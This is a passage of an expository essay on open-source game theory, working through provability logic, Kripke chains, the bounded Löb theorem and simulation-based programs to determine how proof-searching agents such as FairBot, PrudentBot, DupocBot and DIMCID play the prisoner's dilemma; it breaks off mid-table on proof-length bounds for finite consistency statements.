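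Encyclopedia.com's *Provability Logic* gives the example φ(p) = ¬□p. Here p is Gödel's sentence, which asserts its own unprovability, and the fixed point is ¬□⊥, or Con(PA). Henkin's sentence comes from φ(p) = □p, whose fixed point is ⊤, and FairBot's match with itself has the same form.

H is also unique. GL proves that if p ↔ φ(p) and q ↔ φ(q) both hold and are provable, then p ↔ q. PA proves the equivalence for A from the two programs' definitions, so by condition 1 it also proves that this equivalence is provable. The same is true for H. PA therefore proves A ↔ H. This is how Barasz and colleagues show that the outcome of a match depends only on the two agents' formulas.

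The theorem also covers agents whose rules mention their own moves, because a fixed point can eliminate the self-reference. Eliminating it reduces the rule A ↔ □(□A → B), from the discussion of Payor's lemma, to FairBot's A ↔ □B.

### A chain of worlds

One could find H by manipulating formulas, but a method named after Saul Kripke is quicker. Kripke semantics evaluates a formula at a number of "worlds", some of which have access to others, and □A holds at a world if A holds at every world to which it has access. Here the worlds are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each has access to all the lower ones. So:

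- □A holds at world n if A holds at every world below n.
- The other connectives work within each world as usual.

World 0 has no worlds below it, so every □A holds there.

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | false | false | false | false |
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false |
| Con(PA), or ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false |
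| Con(PA+1), or ¬□□⊥ | false | false | true | true |

World 0 represents the case in which PA is inconsistent and so proves everything. PA is in fact consistent, but PA cannot prove this. World 1 represents the case in which PA is consistent but PA+1 is not. In general, world n represents the case in which PA+n is the first inconsistent theory in the tower.

Löb's axiom holds on the chain because it amounts to mathematical induction. Suppose □(□A → A) holds at world n. Then at each world below n, A holds if it holds at all the worlds below that one. So A holds at world 0, then at world 1, and so on up to world n−1, which makes □A true at world n.

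Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that hold at every world of every finite model in which access is transitive and no world has access to itself. These models can branch, but branching doesn't affect the truth value of a formula without letters. If the longest path from a world has n steps, the longest paths from the worlds it has access to take every length less than n, and no other. A formula without letters therefore has the same truth value at that world as at world n of the chain. So GL proves a formula without letters exactly when the formula holds at every world of the chain.

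### Reading off the real action

A boxed sentence □A is true at world 0. If A fails at some world, □A is false at every later world, so each box changes value at most once. An agent's move at a world depends only on the boxes there. Once every box has the same value at two neighbouring worlds, neither the boxes nor the moves change again. A match involves finitely many boxes, and if there are b different ones, the moves settle by world b at the latest.

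The settled value is the program's real action. If a sentence H holds from world N onwards, then ¬□ᴺ⊥ → H holds at every world, because □ᴺ⊥ (⊥ preceded by N boxes) holds only at the worlds below N. GL therefore proves this implication, and so does PA. Since PA is sound, the implication is true and □ᴺ⊥ is false, so H is true. If H is false from world N onwards, the same argument shows that ¬H is true.

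The table also shows the weakest theory in the tower that can prove what the move will be. Adding the axiom ¬□ᴺ⊥ to PA gives PA+N, so PA+N proves H exactly when H holds at world N and all later worlds. This is why adding finitely many consistency axioms to PA is always enough to prove the outcome of a match between two modal agents.

### The earlier matches recalculated

DefectBot defects at every world. FairBot's move against it is □DefectBot(FairBot), which holds only where there are no lower worlds:

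| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot against FairBot | D | D | D | D |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |

FairBot really defects, and PA+1 is the first theory to prove it. PA cannot, because of world 0.

For FairBot against itself the rule is γ ↔ □γ. It cooperates at world 0 because every box holds there. At each later world it cooperates because it did so at all the earlier ones:

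| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |

The move is C even at world 0, so PA itself proves it.

In FairBot's game with R, both moves change along the way. FairBot cooperates at a world if R cooperated at every lower one, and R defects if FairBot defected at every lower one:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
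| FairBot against R | C | D | D | D |
| R against FairBot | D | C | C | C |

FairBot defects at every later world because R defects at world 0, and R cooperates at every later world because FairBot cooperates at world 0. This agrees with the earlier argument that FairBot gets 3 and R gets 0.

SingleBot is the version of PrudentBot that makes both checks in PA. The calculation starts with its move against DefectBot, because the second check refers to that game:

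| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| First check: PA proves the copy cooperates | true | true | false | false |
| Second check: PA proves the copy defects against DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
| SingleBot against SingleBot | C | D | D | D |

The second check fails at world 1 because SingleBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0. The copies then defect at world 1, which makes the first check fail from world 2 on.

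PrudentBot's second check asks instead for a proof that *if PA is consistent*, the opponent defects against DefectBot:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| If PA is consistent, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot | true | true | true | true |
| Second check | true | true | true | true |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

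The condition in the second row excludes world 0, since PA is inconsistent there. Because the second check is true everywhere, PrudentBot's rule reduces to FairBot's, and the copies cooperate at every world.

CooperateBot always passes the first check, so only the second one matters:

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot | true | false | false | false |
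| Second check | true | true | false | false |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

PrudentBot defects from world 2 onwards, so its real action is D. PA+2 is the weakest theory that proves this, which agrees with the direct proof.

*Is there only one FairBot?* suggests that FairBot may be the only rank-0 agent that is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. A program from the comments on that post is a counterexample. Its formula has □□ where FairBot's has □. On the chain, it cooperates against DefectBot at worlds 0 and 1, while FairBot does so only at world 0.

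### WaitFairBot

PrudentBot's success might suggest that a modal agent with a strong enough theory can cooperate with every reasonable opponent. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs that rules this out. For each number K, WaitFairBot_K follows the rule

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)).

The part before ∧ is Con(PA+K), and the part after it is the rule of a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K. Con(PA+K) is true, so it never stops WaitFairBot_K from cooperating after a successful search. But proving that WaitFairBot_K cooperates requires proving Con(PA+K), which PA+K cannot do. On the chain, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at worlds 0 to K.

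| Match | Program | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0, FairBot searches PA | WaitFairBot | D | C | D | D | D |
| | FairBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| K = 0, FairBot searches PA+1 | WaitFairBot | D | C | C | C | C |
| | FairBot | C | C | C | C | C |
| K = 1, FairBot searches PA+1 | WaitFairBot | D | D | C | D | D |
| | FairBot | C | C | D | D | D |

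In the first match, WaitFairBot defects at world 0, so the original FairBot defects from world 1 on. WaitFairBot cooperates at world 1, because FairBot cooperated at world 0, but defects from world 2 on. The two programs end in mutual defection, although each would cooperate if it could prove that the other cooperates.

A FairBot that searches PA+1 ignores world 0, so it and WaitFairBot₀ cooperate with each other. But WaitFairBot₁ also defects at world 1, and this FairBot fails against it in the same way as the original. A FairBot that searches PA+n cooperates with WaitFairBot_K exactly when n is greater than K, so whatever n the programmer chooses, the FairBot will not cooperate with WaitFairBotₙ.

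Barasz and colleagues go further and claim that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough. They only sketch the proof, in a footnote, because the full version "ballooned this section out of proportion". The chain gives a short argument for the claim.

Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot at every world above n, and let K be greater than n. X's move at a world depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds. WaitFairBot_K defects against every opponent at worlds 0 to K, just as DefectBot does, so X makes the same moves against both up to and including world K. Since K is greater than n, X defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K. WaitFairBot_K can cooperate with X at a later world only if X cooperated at world K, so it never cooperates with X.

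The footnote proposes showing that X defects against WaitFairBot_K, but X does not always do so. For example, let X cooperate with Z unless PA proves that Z defects against CooperateBot. This X has rank 1 and defects against DefectBot. WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot, so X cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. WaitFairBot_K defects against X, which gets a payoff of 0. The claim about mutual cooperation still holds here.

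### Why a rank-0 agent cannot improve on FairBot

Theorem 4.10 of Barasz and colleagues is the earlier result that a program needs a third party to tell FairBot from CooperateBot. Formally, if X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

On the chain, the assumption means that X cooperates with FairBot at every world. FairBot then cooperates with X at every world, so its row is identical to CooperateBot's. That row is the only input to a rank-0 agent's formula, so X also cooperates with CooperateBot at every world, and PA proves that it does. The theorem's assumption that PA proves X's cooperation with FairBot excludes no case of mutual cooperation between them, because FairBot cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation PA proves.

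### Is any modal agent the best one?

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, which suggests looking for the best modal agent. However, no program is best in the simplest sense of getting the highest possible payoff against every opponent, because for every program X, some opponent cooperates with everyone except X.

That opponent has to recognise X's source code, which a modal agent can't do, but restricting the game to modal agents doesn't remove the problem. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, then some modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, which makes the mistake of cooperating with DefectBot, and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which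 don't. A sensible definition of the best agent must therefore allow for losses to opponents like TrollBot.

Another difficulty involves JustBot, which cooperates with X when PA proves that X cooperates *with FairBot*:

JustBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

This is also the condition on which FairBot cooperates with X, so JustBot and FairBot make the same move against every opponent. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents make the same move against programs that behave alike. But a program that compares texts and cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit it. JustBot finds a proof that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates and the program defects. If we judged programs only by their play against modal agents, we would rate FairBot and JustBot equally, although ordinary programs can exploit JustBot and not FairBot.

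WaitFairBot adds a third difficulty, since every modal agent that defects against DefectBot misses some chance of mutual cooperation.

Barasz and colleagues argue that PrudentBot is still good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet, because a TrollBot or a JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally. They leave open how to make that argument precise, and list finding a natural definition of optimality as an open problem.

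### What the calculation assumes

The person who fills in the table assumes that whatever PA proves is true, while the programs can use only proofs. A second logic of Solovay's, S, makes this difference exact. Saitou and Noguchi define it by adding every formula □A → A to GL and dropping the rule from A to □A. S proves a formula without letters exactly when the formula holds from some world onwards. The person filling in the table therefore finds the real action by using reflection, the principle that □A implies A, which is unavailable to the programs because of Löb's theorem.

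If PA were inconsistent, the programs' real moves would be those in the world 0 column, and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. If the programs searched PA+¬Con(PA) instead of PA, their real moves would be those at world 1, because that theory is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. WaitFairBot₀ would then cooperate with FairBot while FairBot defects, because WaitFairBot₀ would have found a proof of the false statement that FairBot cooperates.

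The method covers only modal agents. It does not apply to CliqueBot, to Oesterheld's randomized program, or to an agent whose rule refers to all possible opponents, such as one that requires a proof that its opponent is unexploitable. However, *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adapts the definition of a modal agent to games with more actions, where an agent must also know which player it is. A reply to that post described the whole approach as "increasingly deprecated" compared with work on logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences.

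Two of the 2014 paper's authors wrote a Haskell program that does this calculation and used it to check the paper's results. According to Critch and colleagues, it runs in finite time and is fast enough for tournaments between dozens of modal agents. A. M. Berns's ModalAgents (2026) formalizes these agents in Lean. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes ModalAgents as the closest prior work to its own formalization of agents with limited searches, and notes that ModalAgents has no proof lengths because it treats provability as unbounded. Calculations with the chain of worlds also treat provability as unbounded.

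## What changes when the search stops at a fixed proof length?

A computer can only complete a proof search that stops. Critch and colleagues therefore study versions of FairBot and R that examine only proofs of at most k characters. The names abbreviate "defect unless proof of cooperation" and "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
DupocBot(k)(X):
    if PA proves "X(DupocBot(k)) = C" in at most k characters: return C
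    else: return D

CupodBot(k)(X):
    if PA proves "X(CupodBot(k)) = D" in at most k characters: return D
    else: return C
```

The program searches for proofs of at most k characters, and □ₖφ is the arithmetical sentence stating that φ has a PA proof of at most k characters. Critch counts characters instead of lines because a single line can be too long for any computer to store. He also writes numbers in binary, because PA's usual notation for k is k copies of one symbol followed by 0, and a proof that mentioned DupocBot(k) would then be longer than k characters. In binary, k takes about log₂ k characters, which is 40 for a trillion.

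The length limit can change the outcome of even the simplest games. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. CupodBot(10⁹) can search proofs up to about 200,000 pages long, so it finds one and defects.

DupocBot(k) is unexploitable for every k, for the same reason as FairBot. CupodBot(k) never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects.

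### What the limit gains

Only finitely many strings have at most k characters, so every search halts. DupocBot(k) and CupodBot(k) are therefore ordinary programs. If all opponents halt too, the consistency of PA is enough to make DupocBot(k) unexploitable.

When a bounded search fails, PA can also prove that it fails, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. So for each fixed k, PA proves that DupocBot(k) defects against DefectBot, although it cannot prove that FairBot does.

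PA can prove that the search fails for any particular k, but it cannot prove the general statement that the search fails for every k, which is equivalent to Con(PA). A proof that checks every string of up to k characters is also far longer than k characters, so another program limited to proofs of k characters would not find it.

PA also proves the reflection principle □ₖφ → φ for each fixed k. If φ has a proof of at most k characters, PA proves φ and therefore □ₖφ → φ. If φ has no such proof, PA proves ¬□ₖφ by checking all the candidates, and □ₖφ → φ follows. Löb's theorem would therefore be false if we replaced □ with □ₖ for some fixed k, because PA proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥ but does not prove ⊥. A correct version has to start from a single PA proof that covers all large k.

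### The parametric bounded Löb theorem

Critch proved such a version, in which the sentence φ becomes a formula with a parameter k:

**Parametric bounded Löb theorem.** Let p[k] be a formula whose only free variable is k, and let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than log k. If for some number k₁

PA ⊢ for all k > k₁: □_f(k) p[k] → p[k],

then there is a number k₂ such that

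PA ⊢ for all k > k₂: p[k].

The two papers define "faster than log k" differently. Critch and colleagues require f(k) to exceed c·log k for some positive constant c and all large k. Critch's original theorem requires f(k) to eventually exceed every constant multiple of log k, and his proof needs this stronger condition.

The weaker condition is not enough if a proof must write out its last line in full. Let p[k] be "k ≠ k" and let f(k) be half of log₂ k, rounded down. Every proof of p[k] would contain the binary numeral for k and so be longer than f(k). PA can prove this for all k, so it can prove that □_f(k) p[k] is false, and the theorem's assumption holds. But p[k] is false for every k. This does not affect the results about programs, where f(k) is k or k/2.

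### Where the proof spends its characters

The proof follows the one for the unbounded theorem but keeps track of length. It uses three facts:

- **Joining.** A proof of φ → ψ with a characters and a proof of φ with b characters give a proof of ψ with a + b + c characters, where c is a constant.
- **Instantiating.** If one proof establishes φ(k) for all k, then adding a line with the numeral for a particular k proves φ(k) for that k. The total length is at most a constant multiple of log k.
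- **Checking.** If φ has a proof of n characters, PA can prove that it does in at most e·n characters, where e is a constant.

We choose two functions g and h between log k and f(k), with enough room between them to absorb constant factors. If f(k) = k, we can use g(k) = k^(1/3) and h(k) = k^(2/3). For k = 10¹², log₂ k is about 40, g(k) is 10⁴, h(k) is 10⁸ and f(k) is 10¹².

The diagonal lemma gives a formula Ψ[k] that is equivalent to "if Ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]". In the table, g, h and f are short for g(k), h(k) and f(k), and L is a constant multiple of log k, where the constant may differ from line to line.

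| Line | Theorem of PA, for all large k | Reason and cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ψ[k] → (□_g Ψ[k] → p[k]) | definition of Ψ; one proof covers all k |
| 2 | □_L (Ψ[k] → (□_g Ψ[k] → p[k])) | instantiating line 1 costs L |
| 3 | □_g Ψ[k] → □_(g+L) (□_g Ψ[k] → p[k]) | joining costs g + L |
| 4 | □_g Ψ[k] → □_h □_g Ψ[k] | checking costs e·g, which is less than h |
| 5 | □_g Ψ[k] → □_f p[k] | joining lines 3 and 4 costs g + h + L, which is less than f |
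| 6 | □_f p[k] → p[k] | the assumption |
| 7 | □_g Ψ[k] → p[k] | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Ψ[k] | line 7 and the definition of Ψ |
| 9 | □_g Ψ[k] | instantiating line 8 costs L, which is less than g |
| 10 | p[k] | lines 7 and 9 |

Line 9 is the crucial step. Lines 1 to 8 form a single proof with k as a variable, so its length does not depend on k. Proving Ψ[k] for a particular k adds only the characters needed to write k, and for large k the total length is less than g.

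The checking step takes the most work, and Critch assumed a bound on that work instead of proving one. He argued that work proportional to the length of the proof is reasonable for real proof checkers. Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound for one system, PA with two extra constants that name the moves C and D. Their bound, a polynomial of degree 16, is much weaker than a linear one but still sufficient when f(k) = k, because g can be very small. If g is (log₂ k)², the work of checking is on the order of (log₂ k)³², which k eventually exceeds. Proving the bound took 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in their Lean formalization.

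None of these papers gives a value for k₂, and the weaker bound suggests that this method would yield a very large one. For example, k stays above (log₂ k)³² only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶. Critch and colleagues list calculating the required proof lengths as an open problem.

### Playing against a copy

Let p[k] be the sentence "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". If p[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates. PA can prove this for all k from the code, which gives

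PA ⊢ for all k: □ₖp[k] → p[k].

This is the theorem's assumption with f(k) = k, so PA proves p[k] for all k above some k₂. Instantiating that result for a particular k takes a constant multiple of log k characters, which is within the length limit when k is large. Both copies therefore find a proof, cooperate and get a payoff of 2 each.

For CupodBot, let p[k] be "CupodBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)". The code again gives □ₖp[k] → p[k], so for large k each copy proves that the other defects, and both defect and get a payoff of 1.

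These outcomes match those of FairBot and R, but they depend on the budget. If the budget is too small for any useful proof, two DupocBots defect and two CupodBots cooperate. A larger budget therefore helps a pair of DupocBots and harms a pair of CupodBots.

Critch and colleagues also describe a randomized DupocBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and if it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.9 when q is 0.95.

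### Why most people expect the search to run out

Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, over several presentations, what DupocBot(k) does against itself. After about five minutes of small-group discussion, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect. The poll was informal, but Critch had already reported similar results from dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists. They all either gave the wrong answer at first or reached the right one by an invalid argument, such as that the programs will cooperate because cooperating is better for them. Critch says he got it wrong too.

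The usual reasoning is that DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it proves that its copy cooperates, and the copy cooperates only if it proves the same about the first program. The proof would have to contain a proof that the copy finds a proof that the first program finds a proof, and so on. No finite proof could do this, so both searches would reach the limit and fail.

The argument is right about proving cooperation by recording the copy's search step by step. Such a proof would be far too long, because it would include every string the copy tried. But a proof that the search succeeds only has to establish that a suitable proof exists. The bounded Löb theorem does this with a formula, Ψ[k], that refers to its own provability. Ψ[k] does so through its own Gödel number, so the proof doesn't have to contain a copy of itself.

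DupocBot(k) looks for a proof about a program with the same budget k, and its move doesn't depend on what DupocBot(k−1) would do. We therefore can't determine its move by working up from smaller budgets, as one might analyse a repeated game from its last round.

### Opponents with different code and different budgets

Critch extended the result to pairs of programs that share neither code nor budget. Write |X| for the length of X's code, and let G be a non-negative increasing function. He calls a program Aₖ **G-fair** if PA proves, for any opponent X,

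□_(k+G(|X|)) X(Aₖ) = C → Aₖ(X) = C.

A G-fair program cooperates whenever there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation no longer than k plus an allowance for the length of the opponent's code. It may be written in any programming language and may search for proofs in any order.

Critch proves that if G grows fast enough, then for any two G-fair programs Aₖ and Bₖ there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate for all m and n above r. Specifically, G(ℓ) must exceed 6f(2^ℓ), where f is a function that grows faster than log k but slower than k. If the work of checking a proof grows linearly with its length, f(k) = (log₂ k)² works, so G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

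The proof applies the bounded Löb theorem to the sentence "A_m and B_n cooperate for all m and n above k". Deriving the statement for a particular pair in PA then takes two instantiations, each of which can roughly double the length of the proof. The allowance covers this extra length because A_m's code contains the number m, so a larger m also makes the code longer.

Critch and colleagues cite this theorem as showing that DupocBots cooperate with a broad class of programs. But DupocBot(k) has a fixed budget with no allowance for the length of its opponent's code, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. Some allowance is necessary. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and a sentence about DupocBot(n) contains the number n. However large m is, if n has more than m binary digits, DupocBot(m) cannot find a proof that DupocBot(n)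 cooperates, so it defects, and DupocBot(n) defects too.

### A program that always defects

DupocBot(k) looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues also consider programs that look for proofs of implications. One is CIMCIC(k), short for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent cooperates if it does. CIMCIC(k) is unexploitable, and for large k it cooperates with itself and with DupocBot(k).

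They introduce another such program as a way to pre-empt exploitation. It is called DIMCID, for "defect if my cooperation implies defection":

```
DIMCID(k)(X):
    if PA proves "if DIMCID(k)(X) = C, then X(DIMCID(k)) = D"
       in at most k characters: return D
    else: return C
```

Critch and colleagues label DIMCID(k) against CooperateBot an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer. That seems right, since CooperateBot never defects and DIMCID's cooperation could hardly imply that CooperateBot defects.

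Duclaux and colleagues show that for large k the answer is wrong. Let p be "DIMCID(k) defects against CooperateBot" and q be "CooperateBot defects against DIMCID(k)". DIMCID searches for a proof of ¬p → q, which is logically equivalent to "p or q", so

p ↔ □ₖ(p or q).

Any proof of p becomes a proof of "p or q" with one more line. For large k, a proof of p with at most k/2 characters therefore gives a proof of "p or q" with at most k characters, which DIMCID finds, and so it defects. So PA proves □_(k/2) p → p for all large k. By the bounded Löb theorem with f(k) = k/2, rounded down, PA proves p for all large k, so DIMCID defects and gets 3, while CooperateBot gets 0.

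The mistake in the original answer comes from reading "implies" as a claim about consequences. In logic, an implication with a false premise is true. If DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true, so a proof that DIMCID defects also proves this implication. DIMCID's defection is self-fulfilling, just as the defection of two CupodBots is.

The argument never uses q, so it works for any opponent. Against each opponent, DIMCID(k) defects once k is large enough, just as DefectBot would. The chain of worlds gives the same result for an unlimited search, since DIMCID defects at world 0 and therefore at every later world. The correction also settles how DupocBot(k) and DIMCID(k) play against each other, which Critch and colleagues had left open. Both defect for all large k, because DIMCID defects and PA is sound, so DupocBot finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates.

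CIMCIC does not have this flaw. A proof that CIMCIC cooperates does not establish "if CIMCIC cooperates, its opponent cooperates", because the opponent's cooperation still needs a proof. The true mirror image of CIMCIC would defect after proving "if I defect, my opponent defects".

### The cost of the search

Critch and colleagues' code searches for a proof by trying every string of printable characters in alphabetical order. Python's standard list has 100 such characters, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, and few interesting proofs are that short. DupocBot(k) always halts, but for a useful k it would take too long to run in practice.

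Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded Löb theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the first string that both programs try is the proof of their mutual cooperation, both finish in a fraction of a second. More realistically, the programs could use the search heuristics of existing proof assistants. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots built this way could reach cooperation on an ordinary retail computer, but leave this as an open problem. They acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the two implementations may differ, because the proof depends on the details of both programs.

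This reply covers only searches that succeed. Against DefectBot, DupocBot(k) has to try every string before it defects, whatever order it tries them in. A practical version could stop as soon as it proved that its opponent defects, since a consistent theory cannot also prove that the opponent cooperates. But that doesn't help against opponents for which it can prove neither. Duclaux and colleagues call the full search impractical and determine the outcomes of matches by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them.

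Against some opponents, a proof search of any length may fail. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent like a large neural network. They instead study programs that simulate their opponents.

### Cooperation by simulation

The basic program of this kind is the randomized one that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Its full name is ε-grounded Fair Bot, shortened here to GroundedFairBot:

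```
GroundedFairBot(X):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run X on GroundedFairBot's code and return X's move
```

A program that simulates its opponent needs no axioms, proofs or formal language, only the ability to run the opponent's code. When two copies meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations, so the chain lasts 1/ε runs on average, or 20 runs when ε = 0.05.

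Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round. He generalizes this by turning strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for the one-shot versions, and proves that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

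To see why two copies form an equilibrium, suppose an opponent cooperates with GroundedFairBot with probability x. GroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability y = ε + (1 − ε)x. With the payoffs 2, 0, 3 and 1, the opponent's average payoff is

1 − x + 2y = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x.

If ε is below 1/2, this is largest when x = 1, so the opponent does best by cooperating. Oesterheld uses slightly different payoffs, for which the limit is 2/3.

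Unlike FairBot, GroundedFairBot can be exploited. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so it gets 1 − ε on average where FairBot gets 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain of simulations. GroundedFairBot also bases its move on a single sample of a randomizing opponent's behavior. If the opponent tosses a fair coin and ε is close to zero, then about a quarter of the time GroundedFairBot cooperates and the opponent defects, although the opponent would still earn more by always cooperating. GroundedFairBot also doesn't halt if its opponent never halts, whereas DupocBot(k) always halts.

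Oesterheld argued that simulation takes less computation than proof. Critch and colleagues answer that verification can be more efficient if the search prioritizes hypotheses that collapse the loop of programs reasoning about each other, since a single proof can then replace the chain of simulations. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* prefers simulation as the more intuitive approach but lists potentially long run times among its problems.

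### Can the two approaches cooperate with each other?

Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that GroundedFairBot and a program that searches for proofs usually cooperate with each other. DupocBot(k) is one such program. Let B[k] be the statement that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate with DupocBot(k).

- If B[k] has a proof of at most k characters, DupocBot(k) cooperates, by its code.
- If DupocBot(k) cooperates, so does GroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move.

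Together these give □ₖB[k] → B[k]. Oesterheld ignores the limit on proof length and applies the ordinary Löb theorem, but the bounded version gives the same result for large k. DupocBot(k) then finds a proof of B[k], and both programs cooperate.

CIMCIC cooperates with GroundedFairBot without relying on Löb's theorem. It looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and this follows directly from GroundedFairBot's code. PrudentBot also cooperates if its threshold θ is at most 1 − ε. Oesterheld concludes that, under this condition and with ε at most 2/3 for his payoffs, any pair drawn from these four programs is a program equilibrium with mutual cooperation. CliqueBot isn't compatible with any of the four.

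Oesterheld explains the result by noting that playing against GroundedFairBot is much like playing against a copy of oneself. CupodBot(k) is an exception, because it defects against its own copy for large k but cooperates with GroundedFairBot for every k. GroundedFairBot always has a chance ε of cooperating, so it is not certain to defect, and a sound theory does not prove that it will. CupodBot's search for such a proof fails, so CupodBot cooperates, and GroundedFairBot copies it.

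Although GroundedFairBot is compatible with DupocBot(k), with probability 1 − ε it still has to run DupocBot(k) and wait for the proof search to finish.

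## How long is a proof that a bounded search fails?

When a bounded search fails, PA can prove the failure by checking every string up to the length limit. For a budget of k, that proof covers more than 100ᵏ strings, so another program with the same budget could never find it. A shorter proof might exist, but a program can act on its opponent's failed search only if that proof is short enough for the program to find.

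Duclaux and colleagues study this question for programs that all search for proofs in S, their version of PA with constants for the moves C and D. They measure a proof's length in symbols.

### AntiBot

Their first example is a program that searches for a proof of its own defection and cooperates if it finds one:

```
AntiBot(k)(X):
    if S proves "AntiBot(k)(X) = D" in at most k characters: return C
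    else: return D
```

Suppose the search succeeds. Then AntiBot defects, because S is sound. But AntiBot's code returns C after a successful search, so the search must fail, and AntiBot returns D. The sentence "AntiBot(k) defects" is therefore true but has no proof of at most k characters.

AntiBot defects only because its search fails. If S could always prove, in at most k characters, which move a program makes after a failed search of budget k, AntiBot would find the proof that it defects and would cooperate instead. So for some failed searches of budget k, S has no proof of the program's move in k characters or fewer.

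The statement "AntiBot defects" is a version of Gödel's unprovable sentence with a length limit. It is true exactly when S has no proof of it that is at most k characters long. Unlike Gödel's sentence, it is provable in S, because AntiBot halts and a long enough proof can trace its whole computation.

The argument shows that some certificates do not fit within the budget, but not which ones. A program whose search target is unrelated to its own move might be easier to certify.

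### Consistency up to a given length

Let Con_S(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of length at most n ends in a contradiction". S proves this sentence for each n by a finite check, but it does not prove Con(S), which covers all n at once.

Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long the proofs of these finite statements are. As Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, recounts, Friedman proved that the shortest proof has at least n^ε characters for some ε above zero, and he asked whether a polynomial number of characters is enough. The lower bound comes from adapting Gödel's proof. AntiBot can play the part of the self-referential sentence:

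1. If AntiBot(k) found a proof that it defects, it would cooperate. S could prove this by checking the proof that AntiBot found and following the code.
2. The proof of defection and the proof of cooperation would together form a contradiction. Its length is k, plus the cost of the check, plus a few lines.
3. So if n is slightly larger than k plus the cost of the check, Con_S(n) implies that AntiBot(k) defects, and S can prove this implication in a number of characters that grows only with the number of digits of k.
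4. AntiBot's defection has no proof of at most k characters. A proof of Con_S(n) must therefore have almost k characters or more.

If the work needed for the check is proportional to k, the result is a fixed fraction of n. With the degree-16 polynomial that Duclaux and colleagues proved for S, the result is only about n^(1/16).

Pudlák showed in 1986 that for PA and for standard set theory, Con_S(n) has proofs of length polynomial in n, though Gödel's theorem might lead one to expect very long ones. PA cannot define truth for all its sentences, but it can for formulas of limited complexity, and a proof of at most n characters contains only formulas of at most n characters. Using such a definition, PA proves that the axioms in these short proofs are true, that each inference rule preserves truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true, so no proof of at most n characters can end in 0 = 1.

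The definition of truth has to grow with n, so each n gets a separate proof, and these proofs do not combine into a single proof of Con(PA).

Pudlák improved both bounds in 1987. *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent* (Urquhart 2018) cites the lower bound from Pudlák's paper as n/(log n)². Both improvements are for proof systems with an extra rule. The rule lets you name something in a proof, after proving that something has a property, and continue without repeating the property.

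| Bound on the shortest proof of Con_T(n) in T | Which theories T it covers |
|---|---|
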